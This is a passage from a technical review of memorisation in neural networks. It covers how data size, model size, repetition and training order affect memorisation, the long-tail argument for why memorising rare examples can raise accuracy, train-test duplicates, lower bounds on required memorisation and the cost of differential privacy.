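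Attri and Guth have not found the cause. Multiplying the formula by *n* gives a total of *an* + *b* presentations, which looks like *a* presentations per image plus a fixed number, about 75,000 presentations or 700 updates, to get started. If so, the network has to reach a state in which it can memorise, and all the examples help it get there, even when they have nothing in common. The formula only summarises single runs, and the random-pixel runs were irregular. When the batch size and step size grew with the dataset, random-pixel networks trained on a quarter of the images or more did not finish within 100 epochs.

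The result seems to conflict with Arpit and colleagues, who found that noisy data took more epochs to fit as the training set grew. Spare capacity may explain the difference. Song and Ye trained small language-model-style networks on random labels and found that the time to memorise depended mainly on f, the information in the labels as a share of the network's estimated capacity:

$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12.1\,e^{11.1f}$$

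The formula gives about 37 epochs at 10% of capacity and about 3,100 at 50%. Song and Ye suggest that the increase may come from repeated interference between examples that share parameters. If so, a larger training set would spread the initial training time over more examples in a network with ample spare capacity, but would slow training in a network with little. No experiment has yet varied training-set size and network capacity together.

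### Model size, passes and copies

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated memorisation of real text from ordinary prediction by inserting chosen texts into the training data. They trained pairs of language models on the same web text, and added book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts to the training data of one model in each pair. They randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They also removed matching documents from the web text, so they knew the true number of copies, and used the texts with zero copies as the comparison. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

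Larger models memorise more from the same exposure. The Hubble model with 8 billion parameters showed more memorisation than the one with 1 billion at every number of copies, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies. Tirumala and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models needed fewer passes to predict 90% of their training tokens correctly, even at the same learning rate. Unlike the Hubble comparison, their measure doesn't separate memorisation from skill at prediction. Song and Ye's formula suggests that larger models memorise more because the same data fill a smaller share of the model.

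Overfitting can't fully explain why larger models memorise faster, because Tirumala and colleagues' larger models were already ahead before validation performance began to worsen. The one exception was when models had to fill in hidden words rather than continue a text. Smaller models then memorised faster at first but fell behind later.

Each further pass through the data trains the network on every example again, which is how Attri and Guth's networks fit random labels within a few dozen epochs. Training a large language model often involves only one pass, so a text is repeated only if the data contain more than one copy of it. The table shows how well a simple test based on the loss could distinguish texts inserted into the largest Hubble model's training data from similar texts that were left out. Each figure is the chance that the test ranks an inserted text above one that was left out,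 and guessing would give 50%.

| Copies in 500 billion tokens | Passages from unpopular books | Biographies | Test questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 55.6% | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| 16 | 73.2% | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on a single copy of a passage had a faint effect on average, but the effect of 64 copies was unmistakable. The number of copies at which memorisation appears depends on the test. For recent Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on less data, a difference in loss appeared at four copies, but the model began to reproduce the text only at 16. Biderman and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which word-for-word memorisation required considerable repetition. Many apparent cases of memorisation after one exposure turned out to be templates or common phrases.

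Repetition can also lead a model to store content independently of its wording. Wei and colleagues trained further models on varied paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies, and these models could still supply the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times and the prompt was only a name, the larger of these models supplied the details more accurately than the model trained on identical text.

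### Position in training and dilution

Later updates can erase what earlier ones stored. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the texts only during certain parts of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorisation of them, although earlier checkpoints did. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the finished model showed more memorisation than a model trained on copies spread throughout the run.

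The developers of the Pythia models predicted that the models would memorise text from late in training more than earlier text, but in their first experiments they found no effect of training order. According to Biderman and colleagues, better methods, including the difference-in-differences estimates of Lesci and colleagues, later confirmed the prediction.

To study forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues trained a model once on a batch of held-out text, then returned to the usual data. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly and then levelled off. The level was higher in larger models and almost the same whether the batch came at epoch 14, 39 or 63. They concluded that larger models forget less. But a larger model would also predict more of the batch without having trained on it, so the level may reflect general ability as much as lasting memory, which makes it poor evidence that the order of training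 examples doesn't matter.

Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models absorb new text most easily 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. A very early model may not have learned enough language to encode a passage efficiently. No one can yet reliably predict, without training a large model, which passages it will memorise.

In another experiment, *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) trained networks on categories that followed a rule with some exceptions. Networks that trained on exceptions first and rules later did much worse on the exceptions and slightly better on the rules. They saw no exceptions in the last block of training, so recency could have contributed to the difference. Networks that went from simple to complex examples did better on the exceptions than those trained without a set order.

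Memorisation also depends on the total amount of training data. The two larger Hubble models with inserted texts received the same texts the same number of times, but one trained on five times as much other text. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. On nearly all tasks, memorisation in the model trained on more data rose more slowly as the number of copies increased, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution.

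These results do not isolate the cause of dilution, because adding data both puts more updates between one copy and the next and makes more text compete for the same parameters. Attri and Guth's finding that larger training sets need fewer presentations per image doesn't contradict dilution. Their networks kept training on every image until they had fitted it, whereas a Hubble model trains on a fixed number of copies, whether or not it has fitted them.

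### Grokking and the race between two solutions

On some tasks, a network can fit its training set either by storing the answers or by learning a rule that produces them. Grokking, a late jump in held-out accuracy, occurs when the network stores the answers first and learns the rule much later.

Song and Ye studied how this depends on model size, using division in modular arithmetic. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and multiples of p count as zero. When p = 7, dividing 3 by 5 gives 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained networks on half of all possible divisions and tested them on the other half.

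For p = 113, the training half has 6,328 divisions, and storing their answers as if they were random takes about 43,000 bits. At the networks' estimated capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorise the whole training set. Many networks above that size did not memorise first, but reached high accuracy on training and held-out divisions together, so spare capacity is not the only factor that determines whether a network memorises first.

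Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising the examples and learning the rule. They measured how long networks of each size took to fit random labels with the same information content, and how long they took to reach 99% accuracy on held-out divisions. Both times fell as networks grew, but the memorisation time fell faster. The smallest networks could do neither task within the training budget. Medium-sized networks learned the rule first, so there was no delay in generalising. Large networks memorised first, and grokking followed.

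Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began in every run, although grokking began at about 32% fewer parameters than predicted. Formulas fitted to primes up to 139 also predicted that no network would grok consistently once p exceeded about 168. The range of sizes that grokked consistently did shrink, but it was still present at 173, 181 and 191, and was absent at 193, 197 and 199.

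The race explains which solution comes first but not why a network that already fits its training set later learns the rule. Song and Ye cite one proposal, that the rule can produce the same answers with smaller parameters. Weight decay would then slowly favour it.

The evidence comes from small networks trained on arithmetic, and the measured time to generalise may include some time spent memorising. The results for networks of different depth were inconclusive. But the idea of competing speeds fits the image generators of Favero and colleagues, which generalised first and copied training images later.

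### Where the stored content sits

If training stored each example in its own small group of parameters, researchers could find the group and delete it. Feldman and Zhang retrained the last layers of image classifiers and found that most memorisation occurred in earlier layers. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues examined every layer. They gave each ImageNet training photograph an extra label, drawn at random from 100,000. They then attached a small classifier, called a head, after each layer of an image network and trained it to predict the extra label from that layer's output. The heads did not influence the rest of the network, which trained on the true labels.

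By the end of training, the head on the final layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. The head on the first layer predicted almost none, and accuracy rose with depth. The final head failed when the researchers trained it on the output of a network with random parameters, so its accuracy depended on the training of the layers below it. The heads measure how easily a simple classifier can tell one training photograph from all the others, and training makes this easier in the deeper layers. They don't measure how much information a layer's output contains, since the first layer's output must still contain most of the detail in a photograph.

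The researchers then added a penalty that pushed the network to make the final head fail. Accuracy on random labels fell to chance at the final layer but rose for the heads on layers 2 to 6. The penalty had moved the memorisation to earlier layers, so a test of only one layer can miss memorisation that remains in others.

Studies of language models mostly find that memorised text is spread widely through the network. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that memorisation in the Pythia models is distributed, with most of the learning of memorised passages happening in the lower layers and in the parts that process each token separately. Tan and colleagues' adapters also stored more in those parts than in the attention layers. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) also found memorised data hard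 to pinpoint, although it found that some directions in parameter space related to recitation were in early or late layers.

Memorised text also seems to depend on the components that a model uses for all text. Biderman and colleagues describe experiments that transplanted internal activity from one model to another. More than half of the transplants that produced memorised tokens involved only general language-modelling components. Results from unlearning, which alters a trained model to erase chosen content, are consistent with this. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on the largest Hubble model, and none brought it to the state it would have been in without the chosen texts while leaving similar texts intact.

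Text-to-image generators may be different. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) traced memorisation signals to a small number of attention heads, the units through which the prompt influences the picture. Most were in the first layers. The selected heads contained 61% of the neurons that an earlier method, NeMo, had linked to memorised prompts, and 77% when only the first four layers were compared. However, both methods look for the link between a prompt and a memorised picture, so the heads may only trigger a picture whose details are spread across the rest of the network.

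## Why memorising rare examples can raise accuracy

Networks memorise individual examples because doing so lowers the training loss, which doesn't necessarily improve accuracy on new data. Feldman, who introduced the memorisation score, argued that memorisation often does improve it, and that a learner may have to memorise to get close to the best achievable accuracy. Earlier theory of benign overfitting covered problems where other learners did just as well without fitting every label, so it couldn't explain why the most accurate classifiers on many datasets fit nearly all their training labels.

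### The long-tail argument

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of example. In a class of bird photographs, each combination of species, viewing angle and setting can be a kind. The kinds need not match categories that people would name, because they depend on which images the learner represents as similar.

Many kinds of example are rare, but together these rare kinds, called the long tail, make up a sizeable share of the data. Feldman cites SUN, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, in which a few object classes have many examples and most have few. A similar tail exists within a class, since some partial views of a bus or a person are common and many others are rare.

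Feldman also assumes that a learner may be unable to label a kind accurately until it has seen an example of it, and that one example can noticeably raise its accuracy on the whole kind. Singletons, the training examples that are the only ones of their kind, are therefore important. A singleton may come from a kind that will keep appearing in new data, or it may be an outlier that will almost never recur. The learner can't tell which from one example, so it can only be sure of memorising the useful singletons if it memorises the useless ones too.

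In one of Feldman's examples, half of all data come from 25,000 kinds, each with a frequency of one in 50,000, and the other half from 1.25 billion kinds, each with a frequency of one in 2.5 billion. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 9,200 kinds from the first group and 25,000 from the second will appear exactly once. Memorising the labels of the 9,200 is very useful because those kinds make up about 18% of new data, whereas the 25,000 outlier kinds make up only 0.001%.

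A learner that knew the frequencies could ignore the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy. For a learner that doesn't know them, each singleton has about a 27% chance of being useful. With two equally likely labels, guessing on every singleton instead of memorising it makes the learner's error about nine percentage points higher than necessary. Feldman notes that following standard theoretical bounds on the generalisation gap would lead to this worse strategy, because the bounds have to hold even when every singleton is an outlier.

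### What each unfitted singleton costs

Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not fitting singletons. In the basic model, each kind has one label, and the frequency of each kind comes at random from a list of possible frequencies. For any learner trained on n examples,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}]\;\ge\;\text{optimum}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons not fitted}]$$

where the optimum is the lowest expected error that any learner could achieve from the same data, and

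$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. The chance that this kind appears exactly once among n examples is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds that appeared once. A learner that has seen a kind once should expect it to make up a share τ₁ of new data.

The proof rests on the fact that labels in this model carry no information about frequencies. However a learner chooses which singletons to leave unfitted, each one costs τ₁ on average. It can't make up the loss on kinds it has never seen, because the optimum already includes the best possible guesses for those. (The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.)

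Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, a standard model of a long tail in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds, the most common makes up about 8.8% of the data and the rarest about one example in 570,000. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are singletons, or 8,500 examples. Each one left unfitted adds 0.47/n to the expected error, so leaving all of them unfitted would add

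$$8{,}500\times\frac{0.47}{50{,}000}\approx 0.08$$

or eight points. If there are ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses will still get a tenth of the singletons right, which brings the excess error down to about seven points. The best possible learner has an error of about 15% in this case, all of it on kinds missing from the training set, so the learner that guesses has an error of about 22%. With only two labels, guessing does better and the excess is four points.

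The benefit depends on having kinds with a frequency of around 1/n, not just on the number of rare examples. Suppose half the data came from 100 common kinds and the other half from the 1.25 billion outlier kinds above. Half the training set would still be singletons, but memorising them would improve accuracy on only 0.001% of new data.

### Singletons with wrong labels

If a singleton's label is probably right, the learner does best to fit it, even though a few such labels will be wrong, because it cannot identify which ones. Feldman extends the theorem to this case by multiplying the added error from not fitting a singleton by a confidence margin. The margin is the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, leaving the singleton unfitted adds 0.7τ₁ to the error bound. If the given label is no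 more likely than another, the bound gives no reason to fit it.

The argument doesn't apply to a wrong label on an ordinary example. Hundreds of similar examples reveal the mistake, so memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can be harmful. Feldman suggests that networks memorise labels so readily because developers tune them on benchmarks with few wrong labels, most of them on atypical examples.

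In their survey of memorisation and the long tail, Li and colleagues object that this account groups together rare classes, atypical examples of common classes, and noise. Memorising an atypical example can help on others like it, while memorising noise brings risks to privacy and robustness without that benefit. Feldman claims that a learner can't tell an atypical example from noise when it has only a single labelled example. Outside information can weaken that claim. For instance, if a second person checks the labels of all the singletons, a learner no longer has to fit the mislabelled ones to benefit from the rest.

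### From kinds to photographs

The basic model treats all examples of a kind as identical, but no two photographs are exactly alike. In principle, a network could therefore label a training photograph correctly without changing its answer for any other. Feldman points out that altering a classifier to mislabel all its training photographs would barely change its accuracy on new ones.

Memorising a label therefore helps only if it changes the network's predictions for similar images. Feldman calls this coupling. A number λ₁ between 0 and 1 measures how closely the learner's predictions for a singleton match its predictions for the rest of the kind, and the expected error added by leaving the singleton unfitted becomes λ₁τ₁. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has a λ₁ of 1 if the kinds are well separated. Feldman also proved strong coupling for certain linear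 classifiers when the data have many dimensions. For deep networks, he argued only that they behave somewhat like these two types of classifier, so experiments were needed to test whether their memorisation helps on new images.

### Removing the memorised images

In one experiment, Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet training photographs with estimated memorisation scores of at least 0.3, then retrained the image classifier. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed a random 32%.

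Memorised photographs therefore contributed only about a third more to accuracy than average. The random set would have contained about a third of the memorised photographs. If losses added up, those would explain only 1.1 of the 2.6 points lost by removing the random set, so ordinary photographs seem to matter in large numbers even when removing any one of them has little effect.

The benefit per photograph is also smaller than in the Zipf example, at about 0.11/n (3.4 points spread over 32% of the training set) compared with 0.47/n. Many of the removed photographs were probably outliers or only partly memorised.

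*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* reports the same pattern for image encoders trained without labels. In one set of tests, removing the most memorised images from the encoder's training data reduced later classification accuracy more than removing random images did, on all three datasets. The encoders also became worse at estimating depth in photographs, which does not involve class labels.

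### Which training image helps which test image

Removing a third of the training set can't reveal whether a single memorised image helps on a particular new one, as the theory predicts. Feldman and Zhang tested this by measuring influence. The influence of training image i on test image j is

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]$$

where x′_j and y′_j are the test image and its label. This is the memorisation score with a test image in place of the training image itself, so the researchers could estimate it from the thousands of networks they had already trained. If 80% of the networks trained on a photograph of an unusual bobsled label a certain test photograph correctly, and 50% of the others do, the influence is 0.3.

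Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15. They chose the influence threshold because, at that value, two separate sets of 2,000 networks produced similar lists of pairs for CIFAR-100, with about 82% of the pairs in each list also appearing in the other.

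| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended strongly on just one training image, as they would if that image were a singleton. Feldman and Zhang inspected these pairs of training and test images and found that the two images in most pairs looked clearly alike.

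They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained the network 100 times. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall. So the removed images had improved accuracy almost entirely on the test images paired with them. This is good evidence for coupling in deep networks, and it comes from new training runs rather than from the estimates used to select the pairs.

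The pairs include fewer than 6% of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.25, partly because the test set is small. A kind of image that occurs once in 50,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images. Even if the 18,099 images were each the only training example of such a kind, only about 3,300 would have a counterpart in the test set. The rest of the shortfall could come from outliers and wrong labels, or from kinds with several training images, none of which has much influence alone.

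### Near-duplicates in the test set

Some of the measured benefit comes from how the benchmarks were built. Feldman and Zhang found that pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. They regard these as artefacts of data collection, especially common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these were similar images from different sets of photographs.

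Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a trained network to find the most similar training image for each CIFAR-100 test image, and a person inspected the closest pairs. They counted a pair as duplicates if the images were exact copies, differently processed versions of the same shot, or so alike that the difference shows only at a second glance. Of the 10,000 test images, 891 had a duplicate in the training set. A ResNet-110 classifier misclassified 2.9% of these 891 images, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set.

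The researchers then replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source. The average error across six networks rose by 2.73 points, but the networks' ranking stayed the same. Part of the rise may have come from the new images being harder to classify. Removing the duplicates without replacing them would have raised ResNet-110's error by about 2.3 points, whereas replacing them raised it by 3.2.

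These figures are close to those from the influence experiment, which involved 888 test images and a loss of 2.54 points. The two sets of images are probably not the same, since ResNet-110 got 97% of the duplicates right, while Feldman and Zhang's network, which was about as accurate overall, got only 72% of the affected images right. But the sets could overlap substantially, and for the images in both, the experiment would mostly have measured the benefit of having the test images in the training set. Repeating the experiment on the cleaned test set would give a better estimate of how much memorisation helps on images that are similar to training images but not duplicates of them.

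*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) studied 2,047 benchmark datasets and found that duplicates shared between training and test data inflated scores more for models better able to memorise. It measured scores by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a positive example above a negative one. When 5% of the data were duplicated, unconstrained decision trees gained 0.011 more AUC than logistic regression, a much simpler model. When 30% were duplicated, they gained 0.064 more.

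Whether the benefit is real depends on how people will use the model. Barz and Denzler expect such close matches to be rare in practice. This is less clear for malware, because a detector may well have to classify slight variants of apps in its training data. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with a graph neural network. The random forest did better on the full test set because it was better on apps that overlapped with the training data, but the neural network did better on the rest. The paper recommends testing without the overlap. That properly tests how a detector handles unfamiliar apps, but it understates the value of memorisation if familiar apps keep appearing in use.

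Duplicates matter less for models that would classify the images correctly without them. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) studied image networks that were trained on very large collections and then adapted to smaller tasks. It found that removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the results.

### When other kinds predict the label

The seven-point figure also depends on the labels of different kinds being unrelated, so that without the singleton the learner can only guess. In real images, different kinds often share features. An unfamiliar species of owl still has feathers and a beak, so a network may label a photograph of it "bird" without having seen that species. If a network could predict 80% of the singletons' labels in this way, it would need to memorise only the other 20%, and failing to memorise those would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points instead of seven.

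The theorem itself still holds in this case, because it counts only the singletons that the learner gets wrong. What changes is how many of them require memorisation. That number depends on the learner as well as the data, since a better representation can connect kinds that a poorer one treats as unrelated. Researchers can't observe the kinds or their frequencies directly, so they can't calculate τ₁ for ImageNet as Feldman did for the Zipf distribution. (Later lower bounds on memorisation build on Feldman's singletons, as *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) explains, but *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) cites work that warns against reading the need for memorisation too broadly.)

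### Tests on language tasks

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal experiment on three language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on about 7,000 to 10,000 examples per task.

The study used influence functions instead of retraining the model without each example. Influence functions use the trained model's gradients to estimate how much the probability of an example's correct label would change if that example counted slightly less in training. This takes far less computation than thousands of training runs, but it only approximates leaving the example out.

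The most memorised examples were atypical. In the most memorised tenth of negative film reviews, 35.8% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23.2% in negative reviews overall. Many of these reviews praised a film's premise or acting before condemning it. In the sentence task, one of the most memorised examples required the model to treat an iPod as an MP3 player, a pairing that appeared only once in the training data.

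In all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. For film reviews, removing the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The ratio of the two losses is larger than for ImageNet, but both losses are small, perhaps because the model had already learned a lot about language before fine-tuning. The study did not look for pairs of training and test examples, so it supports the claim that atypical examples are valuable but does not show that individual examples are responsible for the effect.

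### Combining rare features

In Feldman's theory, memorising a rare example improves accuracy only on other examples of the same kind. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) argue in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that it can also improve accuracy on new combinations of rare features, even if no training example resembles the combination.

They proved this for a linear model, which adds up the weights of the features present in an example. Suppose the training data contain enough examples to determine the weights of all the common features. One training example has common features whose weights add up to 5, a rare feature that appears in no other example, and a correct answer of 8. To fit this example exactly, the model must give the rare feature a weight of 3. If it learns a weight of 4 for another rare feature in the same way, it can correctly add 7 for a new example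 that contains both, even though no training example did.

The proof requires most training examples to contain at most one rare feature. If two rare features appeared only together, the model could learn their combined effect but not how much each contributes. When the answers are noisy, the model also memorises the noise in each single example, so the possible error grows with the amount of noise and the number of rare features combined.

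Zhou and colleagues then tested small neural networks on adding up the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but the training set also included ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from many alphabets. Each character had an assigned value from 0 to 9 and appeared in only one training example. Each test example contained two of these characters. They trained each network once without weight decay, so that it fitted the training set almost exactly, and once with weight decay strong enough to prevent this.

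| How the network combines the three images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately and adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer onwards | 22.97 | 23.65 |

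Networks that processed the images separately could combine characters that had each appeared in only one training example, and they did much better when they had memorised the training set. The network that mixed the images from the start failed in both cases, although its training loss was also very low. So memorising rare examples helps with new combinations only if the architecture lets the network reuse what it has stored about each part.

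The test reused the character images from the training set, so it measured whether the networks could recombine images they had memorised, not whether they could recognise a new drawing of a character seen once. Strong weight decay may also have harmed the networks in ways unrelated to memorisation, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference between the columns.

Zhou and colleagues note that memorisation can hurt accuracy when a rare feature has a wrong label or a misleading association with other features. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger when the main pattern a network learns is misleading. For example, if nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network may learn to recognise the grass. Training on the few cows on beaches would normally lead it to learn what a cow looks like. If it memorises those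 photographs instead, its training loss can fall to zero while it still relies on grass, and it will fail to recognise new cows that are not on grass.

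## When reducing memorisation costs accuracy and when it does not

Feldman's theorem quantifies the accuracy a learner loses by not fitting the labels of singletons, but not how much of each singleton the learner has to store. Fitting a label might take only a few bits. Theorists later found tasks on which an accurate learner must store nearly the whole example, including details irrelevant to its label. On other tasks, researchers have reduced memorisation without losing accuracy, and accuracy has sometimes improved.

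### Storing irrelevant details

*When is memorization of irrelevant training data necessary for high-accuracy learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) proves a result of this kind for a task in which each example is a string of d bits. A cluster, which corresponds to one of Feldman's kinds, fixes the bits at a random set of roughly √d positions and leaves the others random. After seeing one string from a cluster, the learner has to recognise new strings from it.

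Suppose the strings have 10,000 bits and a cluster fixes 300 of them. A new string from the cluster matches the training string at all 300 fixed positions and about half of the others, or about 5,150 positions. An unrelated string matches at about 5,000, give or take 50. A learner that stores the whole training string can therefore tell the two apart with an error of about 7%. It can't store only the 300 useful positions, because it can't identify them from one example. If it stores 1,000 positions chosen at random, the expected matches are 515 and 500, give or take 16, and it gets about a third of its answers wrong. Good accuracy therefore requires storing nearly all 10,000 bits, although 9,700 of them are irrelevant.

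Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, extended the analysis to clusters with several training examples. They define excess memorisation as

$$\mathrm{mem}_n=I(\text{model};\text{training data})-I(\text{model};\text{cluster})$$

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The second term removes what the model has learned about the cluster itself, which is what it was supposed to learn. Morris and colleagues' measure of unintended memorisation makes a similar subtraction, but has to rely on a reference model because nobody knows the true source of real text.

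The proof starts from the fact that a model can know about a new example only through its training examples. If these are weakly related to the new example, only a small fraction of the model's information about them carries over. Let ρ be the largest fraction that can carry over to a new example, and τ the largest fraction that can be about the cluster. Apart from a small correction in some cases, a model with error rate α satisfies

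$$\mathrm{mem}_n\ge\frac{1-\tau}{\rho}\,(1-2\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The part that depends on α is the information a model needs about a new example to classify it accurately. This is about 2.5 bits at an error of 10% and zero at 50%, the error rate of random guessing. A model with 10% error therefore needs about 2,500 bits of information about its training data if only one bit in 1,000 of that information carries over to a new example.

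Additional examples raise ρ and so lower the requirement. In the bit-string task, two strings from one cluster disagree at about half of the random positions, so the learner can rule those out as fixed by the cluster. This roughly doubles the share of fixed positions among those that remain, and the learner needs only about a quarter as many positions. With 10,000 bits, matching the 7% error takes about 2,650 positions after two examples and 740 after three. With n examples, the requirement falls as d/2²ⁿ, up to logarithmic factors.

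The required memorisation falls more slowly in two other tasks, where each cluster consists of noisy versions of a central point. A learner can average n examples to reduce the noise, and it then needs about d/n bits. If the points are strings of bits, the requirement drops almost to zero once n passes roughly √d log d, because the learner can then work out the centre exactly. If the points have continuous coordinates, the lower bound of d/n still applies beyond that threshold, but Feldman and colleagues know of no learner that attains it there.

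### When the singletons disappear

The number of singletons, or clusters that appear exactly once in the training set, can fall almost to zero without removing the need for memorisation. Suppose a source has k = 1,000 equally common clusters. In a training set of k examples, about 37% of the clusters are singletons. With k log k examples, or about 6,900, clusters average seven examples each and only 0.7% are singletons. Brown and colleagues' bound counts only singletons, so it requires almost no memorisation for the larger training set.

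However, in tasks where the requirement falls as d/n, a cluster with seven examples still needs about d/7 bits. Feldman and colleagues add up these requirements and conclude that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner must store about nd bits in total, as many as the training set contains.

Those factors are large in this example. If d is 10,000, the 6,900 examples contain 69 million bits, but the learner needs to memorise only about 1.4 million, or 2%, for 1,000 clusters at d/7 bits each. Some memorisation is still necessary without singletons, but of a much smaller part of each example. In Brown and colleagues' task, where each extra example cuts the requirement by a factor of four, seven examples per cluster would leave almost nothing to memorise.

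Feldman and colleagues connect their theorems to real networks by analogy. They point out that networks represent similar inputs as nearby points, so natural data look like a mixture of clusters, many of them rare. They acknowledge that real clusters depend on the representation and may not have a simple form. The theorems prove that some simple tasks require memorisation, but not that recognising photographs or predicting text requires it.

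*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) studies stochastic convex optimisation, in which a learner minimises a bowl-shaped loss using random examples. For any learner that memorises its training data in this setting, the paper constructs another that doesn't and has a comparable generalisation error. It does this by projecting the model at random and compressing it with some loss of detail. In this literature, generalisation error usually means the gap between training and expected loss, so the result as stated doesn't guarantee equal accuracy.

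The two results are consistent. In the tasks with noisy copies of a central point, the learners that store the least information also keep only a small part of each example, and the lower bound still applies to them. Compression can remove memorisation that a task doesn't require, but on these tasks, reducing memorisation below the bound lowers accuracy.

### The price of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the memorisation of every training example at once. A training procedure A satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible models,

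$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(S')\in E]+\delta$$

A smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* proves an inequality of this form for any two probability distributions, replacing δ with a measure of how much they differ, which differential privacy keeps below δ.

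The cap on the memorisation score follows directly. Let E be the set of models that give example i its training label. If q is the probability of getting that label without training on the example, the probability with it is at most e^ε q + δ, so

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)\le(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,q+\delta$$

Suppose only 1% of networks trained without a mislabelled photograph would give it that wrong label. Ordinary training on the photograph can push its memorisation score close to one. Under differentially private training with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the score can't exceed about 0.017.

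Applying the definition to the models that get the label wrong gives another cap. Together, the two caps limit every score to at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), whatever q is. That limit is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.995 at ε = 6. A guarantee with ε = 6 therefore rules out almost no scores, although a network trained under it may memorise far less than the limit allows. The scores average to the generalisation gap, so the same limit applies to the gap.

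Feldman's theorem uses the cap to calculate a minimum for how far the learner's expected error must exceed the optimum. In his Zipf example with ten equally likely labels, a learner that hasn't seen a singleton gets its label right 10% of the time. With ε = 1, training on the singleton can raise this to at most 27%, so the learner leaves at least 73% of the singletons unfitted. Its expected error is at least 5.8 points above the optimum. This minimum is 7.1 points at ε = 0.1 and 0.4 points at ε = 3, where the guarantee permits the learner to fit up to 95.5% of the singletons.

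In practice, training can lose more accuracy than this minimum. The usual private method shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, adds up the gradients in the batch, and adds random noise to the sum. The model can still learn a pattern shared by thousands of examples because their gradients point the same way, but the noise easily hides the contribution of a single example. The noise also slows the learning of common patterns, an effect that Feldman's theorem doesn't include.

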